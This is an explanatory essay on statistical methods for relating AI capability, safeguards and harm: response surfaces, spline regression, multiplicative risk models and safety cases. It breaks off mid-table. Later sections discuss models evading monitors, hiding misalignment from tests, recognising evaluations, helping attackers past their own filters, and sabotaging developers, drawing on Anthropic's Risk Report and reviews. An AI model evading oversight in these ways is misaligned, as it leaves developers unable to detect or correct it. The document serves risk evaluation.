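If a₁ and a₂ are both zero, matches are equally good at every level. If a₄ is negative, the outcome along the line of misfit peaks at X = −a₃/(2a₄), which is an exact match only if a₃ is zero.

The stationary point is where the surface is level in every direction:

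X₀ = (b₂b₄ − 2b₁b₅) / (4b₃b₅ − b₄²)

Y₀ = (b₁b₄ − 2b₂b₃) / (4b₃b₅ − b₄²)

It is the top of a dome, the bottom of a bowl, or the middle of a saddle, where the surface curves up in one direction and down in another. Two principal axes cross there at right angles and show which way the surface is turned. The first has the equation Y = p₁₀ + p₁₁X, with:

p₁₁ = (b₅ − b₃ + √((b₃ − b₅)² + b₄²)) / b₄

p₁₀ = Y₀ − p₁₁X₀

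The second axis uses the same formulas with a minus sign before the square root. On a dome, the first axis follows the ridge, where the surface falls most slowly. On a bowl, the first axis runs in the steepest direction and the second follows the valley floor. An evaluator who expects harm to be lowest when safeguards match capability should therefore compare the second axis with the line of fit.

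### Job seekers and variety

Edwards illustrates the method with 358 job seekers who had recently had an interview. They reported how much variety the job offered (X), how much they wanted (Y) and how satisfied they were with it (Z). The estimated equation was:

Z = 5.628 + 0.314X − 0.118Y − 0.145X² + 0.299XY − 0.102Y²

It explained 16.2% of the variance in satisfaction, and every coefficient was statistically significant except those on Y and Y².

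| Feature | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Stationary point | X = −0.951, Y = −1.973 |
| First principal axis | Y = −0.875 + 1.154X |
| Second principal axis | Y = −2.797 − 0.866X |
| Line of fit | slope 0.196, curvature 0.052 |
| Line of misfit | slope 0.432, curvature −0.546 |

Satisfaction was higher when actual and desired variety were both high than when both were low. The equation predicts a satisfaction of 5.48 for people one unit below the midpoint on both measures and 5.88 for people one unit above it. A squared difference would have hidden this finding because it is zero for both groups.

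People were also happiest with somewhat more variety than they wanted. Along the line of misfit, satisfaction peaks at X = 0.432/(2 × 0.546) ≈ 0.40 and Y ≈ −0.40, an excess of about 0.8 units. (Edwards gives about 0.5 in the text, which does not match the published equation.) Predicted satisfaction is 5.71 with that excess, 5.63 at an exact match and 5.37 with an equally large shortage. A squared difference would treat the excess and the shortage as equally bad. The pattern may not be limited to variety. Schönbrodt reproduces a similar equation for the amount of travel in the jobs of 366 business students, and the same calculation again gives an excess of about 0.8 units.

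Some of the squared difference's constraints nearly hold. The coefficient on XY is 0.299, close to the 0.290 that the fourth constraint requires. b₁ violates its constraint most clearly, at 0.314 instead of zero. With this sample, a squared difference would fail the joint test unless it explained about 14% of the variance on its own.

Edwards suggests that high matches are better than low ones because varied jobs also bring autonomy and challenge. That is plausible, but the same people gave all three answers, and someone who rates everything highly would produce the same upward slope.

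The line of misfit also doesn't suit every decision, because both components change along it. An employer can change the job but not the applicant. For someone who wants a moderate amount of variety (Y = 0), predicted satisfaction peaks when the job offers about 1.1 units more than they want. A developer choosing safeguards for a finished model is in a similar position and should look at how harm changes with safeguards while capability stays fixed.

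### An invented AI example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an evaluator scores many AI systems on capability (C) and safeguards (S), each from −3 to 3, and records whether each system has a serious incident in its first year. The outcome is yes or no, so the evaluator uses logistic regression, which predicts the log-odds of harm, the natural logarithm of the odds. The result is:

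log-odds of harm = −3 + 1.2C − 0.8S

Each extra point of capability multiplies the odds of harm by about 3.3, and each extra point of safeguards multiplies them by about 0.45.

| System | Capability | Safeguards | Gap | Log-odds | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, matched | −2 | −2 | 0 | −3.8 | 2% |
| Strong, matched | 2 | 2 | 0 | −2.2 | 10% |
| Weak, underprotected | −2 | −3 | 1 | −3.0 | 5% |

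The two matched systems have the same gap, so a regression on the gap alone would predict the same chance of harm for both. It would also rank the underprotected weak system as the most dangerous of the three, although the strong matched system is about twice as likely to cause harm.

The same equation can be written in terms of the gap and the average of the two scores:

log-odds of harm = −3 + 1.0(C − S) + 0.4(C + S)/2

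The gap matters here, but if a developer holds it constant while both scores rise, risk still increases because of the second term. To keep the strong system as safe as the weak, matched one, the developer would need S = 1 + 1.5C, which gives a safeguard score of 4.

The evaluator needs enough data to notice the problem. The test of equal and opposite coefficients checks whether their sum, here 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, differs from zero. If each coefficient has a standard error of 0.2 and the two scores have a correlation of 0.60, the sum has a standard error of about 0.18. It is then 2.2 standard errors from zero, and the gap fails the test. With standard errors twice as large, the gap would pass, and an evaluator with few systems could easily mistake that for evidence that subtraction was justified.

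### The shape that each claim predicts

People who call safeguards adequate can mean different kinds of fit, which predict different surfaces. If safeguards should equal capability, harm should form a straight valley along the line of fit, with a₄ above zero and a₁, a₂, a₃ and b₃ − b₅ all zero. If safeguards only need to be sufficient, harm should fall as safeguards increase and then level off beyond a boundary. Moderation predicts a twisted sheet with a negative b₄, because safeguards reduce harm more steeply where capability is high. Proportionality describes where a developer's models lie on the plane of capability and safeguards, and does not predict the height of the surface above it.

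A valley is possible only if extra safeguards eventually add harm. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) gives one reason why they might. It models a guard that decides which of an AI agent's actions to send to a human reviewer. Sending more actions at first catches more of the dangerous ones, but eventually the reviewer tires and approves actions without proper checks. The amount of danger that gets through is therefore a U-shaped function of the number of actions sent. The paper states that this result follows from its assumption that reviewers tire, which it has not yet tested on people. Even if the curve is real, it shows a limit on one safeguard. It would be evidence of fit between safeguards and capability only if the best amount of review changed with the agent's capability.

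Evidence for a twist can depend on whether the evaluator measures harm in log-odds or probabilities. The invented equation has no CS term, so its surface in log-odds is a tilted plane, and an evaluator using that scale will find no moderation. An evaluator using probabilities will find strong moderation, because raising safeguards from −2 to −1 cuts the chance of harm by about 1 percentage point for a system with a capability of −2 and by about 18 points for one with a capability of 2. Probabilities are usually more useful for decisions about how much harm a safeguard prevents.

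A quadratic surface is a poor test of sufficiency because a parabola cannot be flat on one side. Suppose harm is zero whenever safeguards at least equal capability, and otherwise equals the shortfall. Fitting a quadratic curve to five systems gives:

| Gap | True harm | Quadratic estimate |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0.03 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.11 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.03 |

The estimates are close, but in them harm is lowest at a surplus of a little over one point and rises again beyond that. A reader could conclude that heavy safeguards are dangerous when they are only unnecessary.

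Edwards and Parry (2018), in *On the Use of Spline Regression in the Study of Congruence*, offer a better tool for this case. Spline regression joins flat pieces along a fold, which they call a seam. With capability and safeguards as the components, their equation is:

H = b₀ + b₁C + b₂S + b₃(S − c₀ − c₁C)(S < c₀ + c₁C)

The last bracket equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The seam is the line S = c₀ + c₁C. Above it, the slopes are b₁ for capability and b₂ for safeguards. Below it, they are b₁ − b₃c₁ and b₂ + b₃. If sufficiency holds, b₂ should be zero and b₃ should be negative, so that extra safeguards reduce harm only below the seam. If adequate safeguards remove all the danger from capability, b₁ should also be zero.

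An older method, piecewise regression, also fits two flat pieces, but the researcher has to decide in advance where they meet. Edwards and Parry recommend estimating this seam even when a theory says where it should be, because the theory may be wrong. In their illustrations, stress at work begins to rise only when demands exceed abilities by some margin, since people may experience a slight excess as a challenge. For AI, the estimated seam would be especially useful because it would show roughly what safeguards each level of capability really needs. Evaluators could compare that estimate with what a developer's framework requires.

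The same equation can test whether a mismatch matters equally in both directions. Symmetry requires 2b₁ − b₃c₁ = 0 and 2b₂ + b₃ = 0, and a fold exactly on the line of fit requires c₀ = 0 and c₁ = 1. A second fold allows for a band in which small mismatches have no effect. Edwards and Parry regard quadratic and spline regression as complementary. A quadratic suits outcomes that curve symmetrically, while a spline suits straight slopes that may differ on each side. However, the software has to find the fold iteratively, and with little data it may settle on one that exists only by chance.

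### How researchers have used the method on AI

No published study appears to have fitted a response surface to the capability and safeguards of AI models, though researchers have used the method to study people's attitudes to AI. *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (2026) analysed 451 survey responses to see how writers' work varied with how much they saw AI as a rival and as a collaborator. *Source-only cross-year prediction of perceived AI capability* modelled how capable people thought AI was at complex tasks, using their trust in its accuracy and how favourably they felt about it. It set a useful standard for claiming a general penalty for mismatch, which was that the interval for the curvature must exclude zero in both survey years.

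The closest work on AI systems is the study of oversight games by Engels and colleagues, which fits a separate slope for each side, much as an unconstrained regression would. But the study used general ability scores for both sides, so it does not show how a developer's whole set of safeguards would behave.

### When a surface supports a claim of fit

A congruence effect means that the outcome is best when the two components match. Psychologists have often claimed this effect on too little evidence. *Response Surface Analysis in Personality and Social Psychology* (Humberg, Nestler and Back, 2019) provides a checklist to correct this and shows that no single feature of a surface can establish the effect. The Change Lab sets out the conditions in a broad and a strict version. In the broad version, the first principal axis must lie on the line of fit (p₁₀ = 0 and p₁₁ = 1), and the outcome must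 peak there along the line of misfit (a₃ = 0 and a₄ negative). The strict version adds that all matches must be equally good (a₁ = 0 and a₂ = 0). When the outcome is harm, the second principal axis replaces the first and a₄ must be positive.

*Exploring the association between social camouflaging and self- versus caregiver-report discrepancies*, a study of autistic and socially anxious adolescents, shows why one condition isn't enough to establish a congruence effect. For anxiety, the researchers concluded there was no such effect because a₃ (6.01) and p₁₀ (−6.78) both differed significantly from zero. Many researchers would once have taken the curvature along the line of misfit, which was −1.14 and statistically significant, as proof of one.

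Even the full list can mislead, because most of its conditions require a result that does not differ significantly from some value, and imprecise data can easily meet such conditions. The Change Lab's example uses 866 reports from one person, who rated their own dominance in a conversation, the other person's dominance and their own happiness on scales from 0 to 100. The tutorial finds that the data meet the broad conditions. But the 95% interval for p₁₀ runs from −294 to 323, and the interval for p₁₁ runs from −32 to 37, so the principal axis could lie almost anywhere.

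The coefficient on the product is almost exactly zero, and the surface is a nearly round dome, with a curvature of −0.008 along the line of fit and −0.009 along the line of misfit. The dome has no ridge, so the best level of this person's own dominance did not depend on the other person's. This person was happiest when both people were moderately dominant, which does not support the idea that matching matters.

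Evaluators can guard against this mistake by asking whether the best level of safeguards changes with capability. On a quadratic harm surface with b₅ above zero, the level that minimises harm is:

S = −(b₂ + b₄C) / (2b₅)

This depends on C only if b₄ is not zero. An evaluator who claims fit should therefore report b₄ with its interval and treat a wide interval for any of the conditions as missing evidence.

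Humberg and colleagues also show that when there is a congruence effect, the method cannot tell which direction of mismatch is worse. If a₃ is zero, the equation along the line of misfit contains only X², which is the same for a surplus of two points as for a shortfall of two. This is a serious limitation for safeguards, where the main concern is usually a shortfall. Humberg, Schönbrodt and colleagues extend the method to cubic equations in *Cubic response surface analysis*, which can test for asymmetric effects and for effects of fit that change with level. But a cubic in two components has ten coefficients, including the intercept, so it needs even more data. Spline regression can test for asymmetry with six parameters.

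### Scales and measurement error

Keeping the components separate solves part of the problem of unlike scales. Schönbrodt points out that adding a constant to one component, or multiplying it by a constant, changes neither the predicted outcomes nor R². The surface keeps its shape, and only the axis values change. An evaluator can estimate how much capability and safeguards each affect harm without assuming that a point on one scale equals a point on the other.

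The line of fit still depends on the scales, because it joins points with equal numbers. If the evaluator in the invented example multiplied every capability score by 1.5, the equation would become:

log-odds of harm = −3 + 0.8C − 0.8S

The gap would now pass the test of equal and opposite coefficients, although the systems have not changed. If an evaluator first estimates the right weights from data, a weighted difference such as 1.5C − S can summarise risk well. But a gap may fail the test simply because the units were wrong, and a gap between scores in arbitrary units may pass by luck.

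Converting two scores to standard deviations from their averages doesn't put them on a common scale. *Toward targeted mental health support* (2026) converted resilience and social support scores this way for casino employees in Macau before testing whether they matched, so "equal" meant equally far from the sample average. If AI systems were scored this way, one with average capability and average safeguards would count as matched even if every system in the sample were badly underprotected.

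Schönbrodt's fit patterns, which pair each level of one component with a best level of the other, don't need a common scale. Researchers could report that 30 milliseconds on a reaction test had the same effect as 1.4 points on a questionnaire, without treating the two as equal amounts of one quantity. The steps on each scale must still be meaningful, because taking the square root of every capability score, for example, would bend the surface.

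Measurement error also affects separate components. The less reliable score gets less weight, as it does in the weighted estimate of the true gap. With enough systems, the test would therefore reject the hypothesis that the two effects are equal and opposite, even if harm depends on the true gap.

Squares and products make the problem worse. If the scores follow a bell curve centered on zero, a squared score's reliability is the square of the original score's reliability. In the earlier example, with reliabilities of 0.90 for capability and 0.70 for safeguards and a correlation of 0.60, capability squared would have a reliability of 0.81, safeguards squared only 0.49, and their product 0.73. Evaluators would therefore measure the surface's curvature for safeguards least reliably.

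Statistical models can allow for this if evaluators know how large the errors are. *Estimating nonlinear effects of random slopes* compares several ways to fit a quadratic surface when the components are estimates. In one example, the question is whether people are more satisfied with life when their reactions to social events are about as strong as their reactions to stress. AI evaluators could estimate the error in each score from repeated tests, as long as they varied the questions and the red teams.

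### Few models and rare harms

A quadratic surface has six coefficients to estimate, and an evaluator may have data on only a few dozen models. Many of these models are related, since developers build several on the same base and train them on similar data. Thirty models from five developers therefore provide less evidence than thirty independent ones.

*Lost in Translation* (2026), a study of how non-native English affects language models' responses, used 34 models and gave each model family its own baseline in the regression. An evaluator could do the same to avoid mistaking differences between families for effects of capability or safeguards. But each extra baseline leaves less data for estimating those effects, and a family whose models all have the same safeguards provides no evidence about what those safeguards do.

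The study also left out a predictor whose variance inflation factor exceeded 5. This factor measures how much overlap between predictors increases the variance of a coefficient. For two predictors it is 1/(1 − r²), where r is their correlation. If capability and safeguards correlate at 0.60, the factor is about 1.6. If developers match safeguards closely to capability and the correlation reaches 0.90, the factor is 5.3, and the standard errors are 2.3 times as large as they would be with no overlap. Dropping either predictor would lower the factor, but the regression is meant to include both.

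With so little data, an evaluator should start with the linear equation and add squared and product terms only if they improve predictions for models left out of the fitting. Schönbrodt cites a meta-analysis of 30 studies of people and jobs in which those terms often added nothing beyond the two components. Simpler equations may be enough for AI too.

Experiments would help more than extra statistics, because running each model with several sets of safeguards would break the correlation between the components. *Legal RAG Bench* (2026) uses this kind of design for a different purpose. It pairs language models with embedding models, which find relevant documents, and tests whether the effect of one depends on the other. It reports an interaction for only one of three outcomes, whether the documents supported the answers. It also says that most evaluators neither test for interactions nor report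 them. Six models run with five sets of safeguards would produce 30 systems but only six levels of capability.

Response surfaces are harder to fit for rare harms. A common, though disputed, rule of thumb for logistic regression is to have at least ten harmful events per coefficient. A quadratic surface has five coefficients besides the intercept, so it would need about 50 events. If 2% of systems had a serious incident, that would take 2,500 systems. Researchers cannot fit a surface for a catastrophe that has never happened, because they have no events to use.

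Evaluators can instead use outcomes that are common in tests, such as successful attacks. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives two measures from an automated attacker called Shade: the share of individual attempts that drew out a harmful response, and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt did. In several areas, including cyberattacks, individual attempts rarely succeeded, but a persistent search could still succeed in most scenarios. For biological and chemical misuse, the attacker succeeded in fewer than half of the scenarios. A surface fitted to the per-attempt rate could therefore make safeguards look strong where one fitted to the per-scenario rate would show them failing.

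Neither measure captures harm directly, because a successful attack on a model that knows little about weapons may have no consequences. The surface would therefore miss part of the effect of capability. To get from attacks to harm, evaluators have to estimate what attackers would do next, and the historical record is of little help. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) says that one of its estimates, the number of attacks a group could carry out, might easily be wrong by a factor of about three.

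### Beyond the tested models

Developers most want to know about their next model, which will often be more capable than any in the data. A fitted equation will still produce an estimate for that model. In the invented example, the strong system needed a safeguard score of 4 to be as safe as the weak one, but no tested system scored above 3. The evaluator has no evidence that a fourth point would reduce the odds of harm as much as earlier ones did, or that safeguards that strong are possible.

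Fitted curves are especially unreliable outside the tested range. In the sufficiency example, extending the quadratic to a surplus of four points gives 1.6 units of harm where the true figure is zero. A confidence interval around that prediction would be wider than one inside the tested range, but it would still depend on the equation having the right shape. Spline regression depends instead on the slopes being straight, which may also fail to hold if a more capable model finds a new way around its safeguards.

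A surface can also have gaps inside the tested range. If developers never release strong models with weak safeguards, one corner of the surface has no data, and its height there is a guess based on the other three corners. Data from that corner would show what happens when a strong model's safeguards fail. Tests in a sealed environment could provide some of it, as long as evaluators can safely let the outcome happen there.

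## Modelling risk from capability and safeguards together

Nuclear engineers estimate the chance of a meltdown from how often pumps, valves and backup generators fail, because meltdowns are too rare to count. An evaluator can estimate the risk of AI harm the same way with a joint risk model, by breaking one threat into steps, estimating how often each step succeeds and combining the results. Capability affects some steps and safeguards affect others, so the combined estimate accounts for both without subtracting one from the other.

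### A model for one threat

Suppose that criminals might use an AI model to attack hospitals' computer systems. Someone has to try, get past the safeguards, and then carry out the attack with the model's help. The expected harm in a year is:

H = N × p × q × D

N is the number of attempts, p is the chance that an attempt gets past the safeguards, q is the chance that it then succeeds, and D is the average damage. Safeguards mostly determine p, and capability mostly determines q.

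In an invented example, 1,000 people a year try to use a model for an attack, and 5% of them, or 50 people, get past the safeguards. If 2% of those 50 succeed, there is one successful attack a year, and at $10 million per attack, the expected harm is $10 million a year. Some of these attacks might have succeeded without AI, so an evaluator measuring the harm the model adds has to subtract the harm that would have happened anyway.

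Measures other than the filter could also reduce expected harm. Under the formula, if better backups at hospitals halved the damage from each attack, expected harm would fall as much as if the filter let through half as many attempts.

### When a gap is exact

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log H = log N + log p + log q + log D

Let the capability score be c = log q and the safeguard score be s = −log p, so that stronger safeguards score higher. Then:

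log H = (log N + log D) + (c − s)

The last bracket is a capability-safeguard gap. Here, two models with equal gaps have equal expected harm if attempts and damage are the same. With base-10 logarithms, each extra point in the gap multiplies expected harm by ten.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success with the model's help (q) | 2% | 20% |
| Chance of getting past safeguards (p) | 5% | 0.5% |
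| Capability score (c) | −1.70 | −0.70 |
| Safeguard score (s) | 1.30 | 2.30 |
| Gap (c − s) | −3.00 | −3.00 |
| Expected harm a year | $10 million | $10 million |

Subtracting percentages would make the stronger model look worse protected, although both models cause the same harm. The safeguards block 95% of attempts on the weaker model and 99.5% on the stronger one, so the gaps would be 2 − 95 = −93 and 20 − 99.5 = −79.5.

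On the logarithmic scale, a gap of zero marks only the worst case, in which every attempt gets through and succeeds. The largest acceptable gap depends on the other two factors. If the limit is $20 million a year, the gap must be no higher than −2.70, or −3.70 with ten times as many attempts.

Subtraction is therefore exact only if both scores are logarithms of probabilities and the factors don't affect one another. Benchmark scores don't meet the first condition, because they measure the share of questions a model answers correctly, not the chance that an attack succeeds. The second condition often doesn't hold either.

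### When capability changes the other factors

Suppose the stronger model in the table attracts four times as many criminals because it is better at hacking. Expected harm rises from $10 million to $40 million, but the gap is still −3. Suppose the model also helps attackers get past its own filter, so that 1.5% of attempts get through instead of the 0.5% the developer expected from tests on the weaker model. Expected harm is then $120 million, but a developer that reused the old safeguard score would still report a gap of −3.

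Let α be the rise in log N, and β the rise in log p, for each extra point of capability. If s₀ is the safeguard score measured on the weaker model, then:

log H = constant + (1 + α + β)c − s₀

In the example, α = log 4 ≈ 0.60 and β = log 3 ≈ 0.48, so each point of capability needs about 2.08 points of safeguards to keep harm constant. The developer would need a filter that let through about 0.04% of attempts on the weaker model, compared with 5% before. A weighted gap still works here, but only while α and β stay fixed, which they would not if a model suddenly became able to switch off its own monitor.

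There is little evidence on whether stronger models attract more misuse. Anthropic (2026) described malicious operations that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one of the cases involved Fable or Mythos-class models, the company's most capable. But those models were available for only part of the period, and Mythos was available only to selected users. The company can also count only the misuse it detects.

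More capable systems could change several factors in the oversight of AI research, some of them for the better. Chan and colleagues suggest that automated research may be harder for people to understand, for instance if it uses new mathematics, and that companies may employ fewer researchers who could check it. Both would raise p, the chance that a harmful mistake gets past the checks. Faster progress could also raise D by making each decision more consequential. But AI could also provide better monitoring tools, which would lower p, and it might make fewer errors than people do.

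Factors can also be linked because they depend on something the evaluator doesn't know. Suppose a filter is equally likely to let through 1% or 9% of attempts, and attackers learn how strong it is, so a strong filter draws 200 attempts and a weak one 1,800. Multiplying the averages, 5% and 1,000, gives 50 attempts that get through and again $10 million in expected harm. But the expected number that get through is (2 + 162)/2 = 82, so the expected harm is $16.4 million.

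### Where the numbers come from

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* describes a much more detailed approach than the four-factor product, with a separate model for each representative attack scenario. The researchers first estimate the baseline risk, when attackers make little or no use of AI, from threat intelligence, past cases and expert review. They represent this baseline as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event can depend on the events leading to it. Unlike a simple product, the network can therefore include factors that affect one another.

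Next, the researchers choose indicators of how much AI helps, such as test results, and estimate how the factors in the model change with each one. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), the companion paper to *Toward Quantitative Modeling*, explains that the links between capability and risk are too complex for a formula. Experts instead estimate the value of each factor at several levels of capability, giving a best guess and a confidence interval. They follow a version of the Delphi method, in which participants discuss and revise their estimates before someone combines them.

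Nine cybersecurity experts took part in the Delphi study. Language models supplied further estimates, and one expert checked these for implausible values. The researchers then ran Monte Carlo simulations, which draw a value for every factor from its range, calculate the risk and repeat this many times. The output is a range of possible risks for each scenario.

A range can be very wide even when every input looks reasonable. Suppose that each of the four factors in the hospital example could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, in the sense that a 95% interval runs from a third of the estimate to three times it. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, the combined estimate could be wrong by a factor of:

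3^√4 = 9

Expected harm could therefore be anywhere from about $1.1 million to $90 million. The average over that range is about $19 million, almost twice the central estimate of $10 million, because the high values raise the average more than the low ones reduce it. If all four errors went the same way, the estimate could be wrong by a factor of 81. A developer that published only the central estimate would overstate its precision.

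Critics of these models say the inputs are guesses, and people who build the models share the worry. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) noted that getting estimates from experts is slow and expensive. They also doubted that it works well for questions as new and technical as those about AI risk, since few people understand both AI development and, say, biological weapons. Some wanted to use language models in place of experts, but nobody has yet shown that this works for such questions.

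*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends Bayesian methods, which start with an expert's estimate and update it as test results arrive. If an expert thinks a filter lets through about 5% of attacks, and is about as confident as someone who had seen one attack succeed in 20 attempts, then three successes in 200 new attempts would lower the estimate to 4/220, or 1.8%, with the new results counting ten times as much as the expert's opinion. This works only for factors that evaluators can test, and red-teaming can't measure how many people will attempt a biological attack next year or how many would die.

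### Safety cases

Google's framework requires a safety case, a structured argument that risk is acceptable, at each critical capability level. Developers of other dangerous technology used safety cases long before AI companies did. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, takes its definition of a safety case from a British defence standard and describes two forms. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model can't do the dangerous thing, so all the evidence concerns capability. If that argument fails, the developer needs a control case, which depends on the safeguards.

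*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) works out a control case for a hypothetical developer. The threat is a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 who wants an AI assistant's help to cause large-scale harm. The developer must show that the assistant keeps expected harm below a threshold.

The developer first pays a red team to try to get a set of harmful requests answered, and records how many hours this takes. Account bans slow the work down, so a separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account, and the developer adds that time to the first team's results. The resulting curve shows how much time the safeguards add to an attacker's work.

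Time then connects the safeguards to capability. Let g(t) be the chance that someone succeeds after spending time t, and f(t) the distribution of how long people are willing to keep trying. With N attempts a year and average damage D, the risk is:

R = N × D × ∫ g(t) f(t) dt

Capability tests help experts to estimate g for an assistant with no safeguards. Safeguards stretch that curve. If a novice makes Q requests a day, then r requests take r/Q days without safeguards. With safeguards they take an extra E(r) days, so:

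g_with(r/Q + E(r)) = g_without(r/Q)

A novice thus reaches the same chance of success, but later, and many will have given up by then. The developer calculates the risk with the protected assistant and subtracts the risk with no assistant at all. (Clymer and colleagues print the curve for an unprotected assistant in the formula for risk without AI, but their definitions call for the curve without AI.)

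The next table applies this to 100 attempts a year, with invented numbers. The safeguards triple the time it takes to get help, so a person who tries for three months gets only as far as they would in one month without safeguards.

| How long the person keeps trying | Attempts a year | Chance of success, no AI | Chance, AI without safeguards | Chance, AI with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 80 | 0 | 0.1% | 0 |
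| 3 months | 15 | 0 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 12 months | 5 | 0.4% | 5% | 1.5% |
| Expected successes a year | | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.09 |

Safeguards reduce the number of successes the assistant adds each year from 0.46 to 0.07, a drop of about 85%. Most of the remaining risk comes from the five people who are prepared to spend a year trying, which a filter's overall success rate would not show.

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions and say that some are false, though a developer can choose cautious values. One assumption is that attempts are independent. A universal jailbreak, a single method that gets any request answered, would make many attempts succeed together. They therefore simulated one appearing and disabling the safeguards overnight. In their example, risk took three months to pass the threshold, because a novice still needs time to use the answers. The hypothetical developer promises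 to fix the safeguards or restrict access within one month, before risk would pass the threshold.

The complete argument depends on a claim at each link. One is that experts say no other route to serious harm exists. Others are that the requests represent what attackers would ask, the red team is at least as skilled as a novice, and the model behaves in tests as it does in use. It also requires that the risk model is cautious, the developer responds within a month, and the safeguards stay in place. Apart from the final comparison with the threshold, the case rests on about ten such claims. If the claims were independent and each had a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten were true would be about 60%. A false claim wouldn't necessarily mean that the risk was high, especially if the other estimates were cautious. Listing the claims separately lets a reader see which one to challenge,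 which is harder with a single score or a verdict of "adequate".

Clymer and colleagues call their risk model a toy with very uncertain inputs, but argue that it is more useful than having no model. They warn that overcautious estimates could "cry wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily. The method suits only slow threats, because a developer would have no time to respond if an attacker could cause serious harm with a few requests or within days.

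### Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report

Writing a safety case for a real model takes a lot of work. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes Anthropic's pilot report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 might sabotage its developers. The report took six months, drew on information from hundreds of people and ran to 60 pages. Bowman says that real deployments imposed constraints that hypothetical exercises had missed, and that without monitoring, current models could already do "a lot of quite scary things". A safety case based only on the model's inability to cause harm would therefore no longer have been enough.

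Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is about three times as long. Its argument about misalignment has eight main claims. Claim 1 is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine the company's oversight deliberately without detection. Claims 2 to 6 deal with three kinds of misalignment:

| Kind of misalignment | How likely or harmful it is | Whether Anthropic would stop a catastrophe |
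|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low (Claim 2) | Likely (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, appearing only in some contexts | Expected harm is low (Claim 4) | Likely (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely (Claim 3) | Somewhat likely (Claim 6) |

Claim 7 is that Anthropic has thought of enough ways for things to go wrong, and Claim 8 is that the risk of someone deliberately engineering misalignment is low.

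Each row of the table is a multiplicative risk model in words. Anthropic accepts a weaker argument about stopping pervasive misalignment because it thinks such misalignment is very unlikely. But multiplying "very unlikely" by "only somewhat likely to be stopped" could give one chance in 100 or one in 100,000, and readers can't tell which from the verdict that overall risk is low.

The factors in each row may also fail together. Anthropic argues that, for many kinds of harm, a misaligned model would have to act repeatedly and that monitors would probably catch it at least once. If monitors had an independent 30% chance of catching each attempt, they would have a 97% chance of catching at least one of ten attempts. But if the model had found a reliable way past the monitors, they might catch none.

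This is why so much depends on Claim 1. A model with strong covert capabilities could hide its misalignment in tests, which undermines Claim 3, and then evade monitoring, which undermines Claim 6. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has such capabilities. If it does, the chance of hidden misalignment is 10% and monitoring fails 90% of the time. If it doesn't, the figures are 0.5% and 20%. The overall chance of hidden misalignment that nobody stops is:

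0.1 × 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.9 × 0.005 × 0.20 ≈ 1%

An evaluator who multiplied the average chance of misalignment (1.45%) by the average chance that monitoring fails (27%) would get only 0.4%.

Anthropic acknowledges the problem in the first of its four stated limitations, which is that covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes. The others are that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks, and that some misalignment that appears only in particular contexts may be more harmful and harder to find than expected.

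Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk to "low" after the cybersecurity incidents. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low", but with less confidence, because its best tests no longer detect further capability gains.

The evidence behind such ratings can be weak. In its review of the February report, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey that Anthropic had used to judge whether AI could automate research. Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one, and METR recommended a bigger sample and more detailed answer options. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. A better survey wouldn't fix this omission, because it is in the risk model rather than the data.

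A safeguard may also be missing where the developer assumes it is working. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes Anthropic's disclosure in August that its biological classifiers did not run on exchanges with contractors for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic downgraded its February verdict on known chemical and biological weapons as a result. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) adds that the company was concerned similar gaps might exist elsewhere.

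Contractors may be much less likely than the public to seek a weapon, so the added risk could have been small. But the case shows why p should include coverage. Suppose a filter doesn't run on 5% of attempts and misses 5% of the rest. The chance of getting through is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05, or almost 10%. Improving the filter until it missed only 1% would still leave a chance of about 6%. Most of that would come from attempts made where the filter doesn't run, which red-teaming the filter would not reveal.

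Unlisted threats are harder still, because leaving a threat out of a risk model has the same effect as setting its risk to zero. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic's report has no threat model or rating for offensive hacking, although the company's models had broken into real systems during tests. The omission follows from Anthropic's policy, whose table of thresholds omits cyberattacks, and the company does test hacking ability elsewhere. Still, the report's four ratings of "low" do not show that total risk is low.

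Outside reviewers can find some of these gaps, depending on what they see. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relies only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but requested no redactions. Reviewers who see only a report can judge whether its claims support its conclusion, but they can't check, for example, whether a monitor was switched on.

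### Study designs that separate the components

A risk model needs separate estimates of p and q, and of whether one changes with the other. Evaluators can get these from experiments on test tasks. Suppose that they attack two models, each with and without the same filter, and record how often the attackers complete a harmful task:

| | Safeguards off | Safeguards on | Share of successes that remain |
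|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 10% | 1% | 10% |
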